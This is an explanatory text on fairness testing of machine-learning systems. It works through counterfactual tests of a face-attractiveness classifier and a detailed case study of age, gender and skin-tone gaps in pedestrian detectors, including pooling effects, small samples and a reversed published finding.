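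| Change to the picture | Labels that changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Pale skin made the classifier much more likely to label a face attractive. Brightening the picture, the control in the last row, had no such effect. Retraining the classifier to give each face and its edited version similar scores reduced the result for black hair and pale skin from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

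The causal graph had little effect in this experiment, since none of the edited attributes influenced another. Dash and colleagues also left out gender, because social perceptions of it are too inconsistent for them to draw a defensible graph. The method depends on the graph being correct, and they call it an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

Under computer vision, Chen and colleagues describe seven methods for testing image software. Five, including ImageCFGen, test individual fairness, and only those of Balakrishnan and Pu compare groups. The two kinds of test overlap, though, because Dash and colleagues score ImageCFGen's edits by taking the rate of "attractive" labels among the edited faces and subtracting the rate among the originals. This score is an SPD calculated on matched pairs, so opposite changes cancel, as they do in signed AOD. Brightening the picture changed nearly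 one label in five, but the score was almost zero. If an edit to skin colour produced the same figures, the classifier would pass a group test on these pairs and fail the causal test for 19% of the people in them.

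## A worked case: pedestrian detection

A pedestrian detector takes a picture from a car's camera and draws a box around each person it finds. It gives each box a confidence score, and the car can discard boxes with low scores. If the detector misses someone, the software that steers and brakes may get no signal that anyone is there. So the favourable outcome for a pedestrian is to be detected, and the usual measure is the miss rate, the share of people in the pictures that the detector misses.

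Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors for group fairness in *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), which they revised in 2024 and published in a software-engineering journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They give the miss rates for every detector and group, so readers can recombine the figures and look for differences that don't show in the averages.

### The detectors, pictures and labels

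All eight detectors were widely studied at the time, though newer ones have since appeared. Four, YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, detect many kinds of object, such as cars and traffic lights. The other four, ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet, are designed to detect pedestrians.

The pictures come from four datasets of street scenes. EuroCity covers seven European cities, and BDD100K covers New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

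| Dataset | Images | Time of day | Adults | Children | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 1,525 | Day | 4,568 | 233 | 2,357 | 1,822 |
| EuroCity-Day | 2,427 | Day | 4,498 | 100 | 1,726 | 1,646 |
| EuroCity-Night | 2,126 | Night | 4,165 | 68 | 1,265 | 1,318 |
| BDD100K | 2,233 | Both | 6,293 | 190 | 3,457 | 2,479 |
| Total | 8,311 | | 19,524 | 591 | 8,805 | 7,265 |

None of the datasets had gender or age labels, so two annotators working independently added them by hand, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden by other objects. For skin tone, Li and colleagues used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K, 2,724 with light skin and 789 with dark skin.

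They measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of people on whom the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because children are rare. Two annotators who each labeled a random 2% of the people as children would agree about 96% of the time, but their kappa would be around zero. The actual values ranged from 0.80 for gender to 0.925 for age, both in EuroCity-Day. By convention, anything above 0.81 is almost perfect agreement. The annotators could still agree on a wrong label, for example by both mistaking the same short adult for a child.

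To decide whether a detector had found someone, Li and colleagues compared its box with the one in the dataset:

intersection over union = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

The person counts as found if the result is above 50%. If the two boxes are the same size and are offset sideways by a quarter of their width, the result is 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 60%, so the person counts as found. If the offset is a third of their width, the result is exactly 50%, which counts as a miss.

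### Why two measures become one

SPD and EOD differ in lending because some applicants are not creditworthy. In detection, the true label records whether a person is there, and for everyone the annotators labelled, the answer is yes. *Y* is therefore 1 throughout both groups, and

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = 1)

The left side is a group's rate of favourable outcomes, and the right side is its true-positive rate. Subtracting the privileged group's figure from the unprivileged group's gives SPD on the left and EOD on the right, so the two must be equal. The miss rate (MR) is one minus the true-positive rate, which gives

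SPD = EOD = TPR₀ − TPR₁ = MR₁ − MR₀

With children as the unprivileged group, the result is 23.75 − 43.89 = −20.14 percentage points. The base rate is 100% in both groups, so the conflicts that unequal base rates cause in lending do not arise.

AOD also needs a false-positive rate for each group, which can't be calculated here. A false positive is a box around something that is not a person, such as a post, so it has no age or gender to group it by. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, leave AOD out for this reason. The rate's denominator also includes true negatives. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, point out that these are undefined in detection, because nobody can count all the places where a detector rightly drew no box.

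Comparing miss rates between groups does not account for false alarms. A detector that drew boxes all over the street could find nearly everyone in both groups and pass the fairness test, but the car would keep braking when no one was there, which can cause accidents. Testers should therefore report the share of boxes that contain a real person alongside the miss rates.

### What the averages hide

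The last column below gives the published averages over all eight detectors. The other two columns split the same results by type of detector.

| Miss rate | Four general detectors | Four pedestrian detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 34.9% | 52.9% | 43.89% |
| Adults | 9.3% | 38.2% | 23.75% |
| Women | 7.8% | 35.2% | 21.52% |
| Men | 7.0% | 33.6% | 20.32% |
| Dark skin | 3.6% | 55.8% | 29.71% |
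| Light skin | 6.2% | 54.1% | 30.15% |

The age gap is by far the largest, at 20.14 percentage points (Li and colleagues write it as "20.14%"). The detectors missed children 1.85 times as often as adults. All eight detectors did significantly worse on children, and so did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The average gender gap, 1.19 percentage points before rounding, was not significant.

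Khoshkdahan and colleagues judge the size of a gap separately from its significance, using Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 × (arcsin √MR₀ − arcsin √MR₁)

They treat 0.2 or more as a medium to high impact. The formula gives about 0.43 for age and 0.03 for gender when applied to the averages in the table.

The general detectors missed far fewer adults than the average of 23.75% and the specialised ones far more, so the average describes neither type. For skin tone, three of the four general detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) missed light-skinned people significantly more often, while three of the specialised ones missed dark-skinned people somewhat more often. These differences largely cancel in the average, as opposite gaps do in signed AOD, leaving a misleading difference of 0.44 points.

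Ranking the detectors by their gaps would be worse still. CSP has the smallest age gap, 12.68 points, but it missed 50.42% of the children, while Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.82 points and missed only 26.06%. If a carmaker chose CSP over Faster R-CNN for its better EOD, its cars would miss nearly twice as many children. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) found the same problem with older methods. The best of them missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the next-best method.

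Annotators gave 20,115 people an age label but only 16,070 a gender label. If everyone with a gender label also had an age label, the published averages imply a miss rate of about 38% for the roughly 4,000 people with only an age label, compared with 21% for those with a gender label. The people without a gender label were probably harder for both annotators and detectors to make out. The gender comparison therefore covers an easier set of pedestrians than the age comparison.

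### Day, night and a trap in pooling

Li and colleagues also split the results by time of day. The last column gives the share of each group photographed at night, inferred from the miss rates they reported.

| | Day | Night | Overall | Share at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children missed | 41.25% | 63.20% | 43.89% | 12% |
| Adults missed | 18.80% | 37.72% | 23.75% | 26% |
| Age gap (points) | 22.45 | 25.48 | 20.14 | |
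| Women missed | 17.32% | 36.57% | 21.52% | 22% |
| Men missed | 17.24% | 33.20% | 20.32% | 19% |
| Gender gap (points) | 0.09 | 3.37 | 1.19 | |

The overall age gap is smaller than the gap by day and smaller than the gap by night. That looks like an error, but it follows from the last column. Detectors miss many more people in the dark, and about a quarter of the adults were photographed at night, against an eighth of the children. The night pictures therefore raise the adults' overall rate more:

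adults: 0.74 × 18.80 + 0.26 × 37.72 ≈ 23.7

children: 0.88 × 41.25 + 0.12 × 63.20 ≈ 43.9

If the same share of children as adults had been photographed at night, the children's overall miss rate would have been about 47%, and the gap about 23 points. For gender, pooling day and night pictures widens the gap instead. A slightly larger share of the women were photographed at night, which raises their overall miss rate. With equal shares, the gap would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.19. Neither correction changes the main finding, but a tester who compared two datasets by their overall gaps could easily mistake a difference in the share of night pictures for a difference in fairness.

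At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of them. From day to night, the miss rate rose by 19 percentage points for women and 16 for men. This comparison can be treated as a test of parity in robustness, with darkness as the disturbance, but it is rough because the night pictures show different streets and people.

The three-point rise in the age gap at night is weak evidence. The published percentages fit a total of only 71 children in the night pictures, so chance alone could move their miss rate by about 11 points in either direction.

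The results for rain have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that three of the four specialised detectors no longer showed a significant age bias in rainy pictures, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. However, the average gap was almost the same in the rain (21.57 points) as without it (21.28). Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy pictures included only about 20 children. The sample was too small for the test to detect the gap.

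### Whether a gap caused by size is a fairness bug

Even the full set has only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. If each child is treated as a separate observation, the margin of error for the children's average miss rate is about four points, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. To check whether the imbalance mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the test with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the gap stayed significant for every detector. This check offers limited reassurance, because drawing fewer adults at random should leave their miss rate about the same and adds no children.

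Brandão's data included even fewer children, about 41 (7%) of the 589 labelled pedestrians in a dataset of urban photographs. He compared 33 detection methods, and 27 missed children more often than adults, including the best 24. On average, the miss rate for children was about four percentage points higher, or 1.3 times the rate for adults. (The paper prints "0.04 percentage points", but the figure is a fraction.) The gender difference was not significant. His significance test treated each method as a data point, but all the methods were tested on the same few children, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 33 independent tests would be. Still, the later study also found that children were missed more often, using different pictures and mostly newer technology.

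Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. Children's bounding boxes are smaller than adults', and the people the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. Pathiraja and colleagues tested this idea in a driving simulator, where they could vary the pedestrians and the weather separately. Their detector, DETR, processes the whole image at once and has a newer design than most of the detectors above. They concluded from the simulations and a set of real photographs that body size and skin tone both affected detection, and that these effects depended on how each group was distributed in the scene.

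Size may be only part of the explanation. Brandão suggests that children also run, play and bend down more, and that detectors learn mostly from pictures of adults. A direct check would compare children with adults who are equally tall in the picture.

The rule that excluded anyone under 50 pixels probably makes the published gap too small. A person's height in the picture shrinks in proportion to distance:

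height in pixels = camera constant × real height ÷ distance

If a camera's constant is 1,000, an adult 1.7 metres tall is more than 50 pixels tall in the image up to a distance of 34 metres, but a child 1.1 metres tall is only up to 22 metres. Between those distances, the test includes adults but leaves out children, who would be especially hard to detect.

A gap with this physical cause can still be a fairness bug, because Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug by the condition the software has to meet, whatever the cause of the failure. If the requirement is equal miss rates for children and adults, every one of these detectors has a bug. One could argue that the detector responds only to size and would also miss an equally small adult, much as a lender that looks only at income treats men and women with the same income alike. The comparison is weak because low income can be a reason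 to refuse a loan, but being small is no reason for a car to overlook someone. The annotators could see these children well enough to judge their age, so the pictures contained the information a detector needed.

Requiring only equal miss rates would be a mistake, because engineers could meet that requirement by making the detector miss 43.89% of adults too. It would be safer to limit the miss rate for each group, with separate limits for different distances. Brandão notes that we may want to protect children even more than other pedestrians, which would justify a stricter limit for them.

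Li and colleagues argue that fairness and performance can improve together, for instance by brightening the pictures, since the detectors missed fewer people by day and also had smaller gaps. The daytime results do not establish this, because a brightened night picture still differs from one taken by day. Of the eight detectors, the general ones were much better overall but had a larger age gap than the others, 25.5 points against 14.8. They are still preferable, mainly because they missed far fewer children.

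### The skin-tone finding that disappeared

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, reported a bias against dark-skinned pedestrians. A King's College London press release, *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, publicized the finding and added that the bias increased significantly in low contrast and low brightness. In the revised paper, detectors miss light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points on average and 3.16 points at night. The cause of the reversal is unclear. Pathiraja and colleagues still cited the study in 2024 as evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned people more, so anyone who quotes the study needs to check which version they have.

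An earlier version concluded that low contrast put children and women at a greater disadvantage, but in the final version the age gap is largest at medium contrast (21.05 points) and almost the same at low (18.32) and high (18.08) contrast.

The skin-tone labels came from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which is often cited for the opposite result. The researchers paid three crowd workers to classify each sufficiently large pedestrian in BDD100K as lighter or darker on the Fitzpatrick scale, and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. They then compared eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN on average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more people and gives fewer false alarms.

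| Overlap needed to count as found | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 |

There is hardly any gap under the 50% rule, which Li and colleagues also use, but a large one under the stricter rule. This suggests that the detectors found dark-skinned people about as often as light-skinned people but placed the boxes less precisely. An imprecise box could matter if the car uses it to judge where a person is, so the choice of rule is part of the fairness requirement.

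The larger gap is also uncertain. The main comparison included only 100 dark-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculate that the score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points. Confirming a true gap of five points would require about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. The gap at 75% persisted across models and when partly hidden people were excluded, which supports a real effect. In one model, giving dark-skinned people three times the weight during training raised the scores of both groups. In night-time pictures, the gap reversed, but only 15 of the people in them had dark skin.

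*ICON² (2023)* criticises research on driving scenes for observing such gaps without separating skin tone from factors correlated with it, such as crowding.

### Newer detectors and driving decisions

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors in 2025, including versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They compared body positions instead of demographic groups. At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road typically is, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 for a part of the head. When they repeated the analysis on large figures only, every difference was in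 the same direction.

A gender gap of one or three points could arise simply because more of the women in the pictures were standing still. The confidence cut-off affects the miss rate even more. The smaller general version of YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of pedestrians with no cut-off and 62.0% with a cut-off of 0.75, so a miss rate means little unless the tester states the cut-off.

There is little evidence on how newer detectors perform across demographic groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M (2025)* reports that YOLO11 detected between 82% and 83% of people across groups defined by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone, and that the small differences between groups went in opposite directions in two datasets. The comparison used general photographs rather than street scenes and did not include age.

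Researchers have also begun to test models that interpret a scene or decide what the car should do. *AutoTrust (2024)* tested vision-language models with questions about driving scenes. General-purpose models were about 5% to 10% less accurate on questions about older pedestrians than on questions about younger ones. They were also less accurate on questions about people of colour. Models adapted to driving showed no consistent pattern by race.

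In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would stop for a pedestrian. To test language models, they wrote 3,157 descriptions of real scenes with a pedestrian about to cross, then added a personal characteristic and changed nothing else, as in a causal test. One small model, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was unstated but only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. All four language models stopped less often for this group than for others, and three of them almost always stopped for most other groups.

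Yoldas and colleagues could not edit the pictures as cleanly when testing vision-language models, so they had each model predict the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those predictions. A gap shows that the model's decisions vary with the characteristics it predicts, which may not be the person's actual ones. The models also often failed to stop the car. Even when they had concluded that a pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop, their typical rate of deciding to stop ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model.

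The text tests stated that a pedestrian was present, so a detector with equal miss rates would not have prevented these differences. A car could detect pedestrians from every group at the same rate and still give way to some groups less often.

These experiments measure miss rates on single pictures, not how often cars hit pedestrians. Brandão expects accident rates to differ from these miss rates because a car photographs the same pedestrian many times as it approaches, and many cars also carry laser sensors. The experiments also do not test the detection systems in cars on the road. Georgia Tech acknowledged in 2019 that Wilson and colleagues could not examine the industry's own models and training data because the companies do not publish them.
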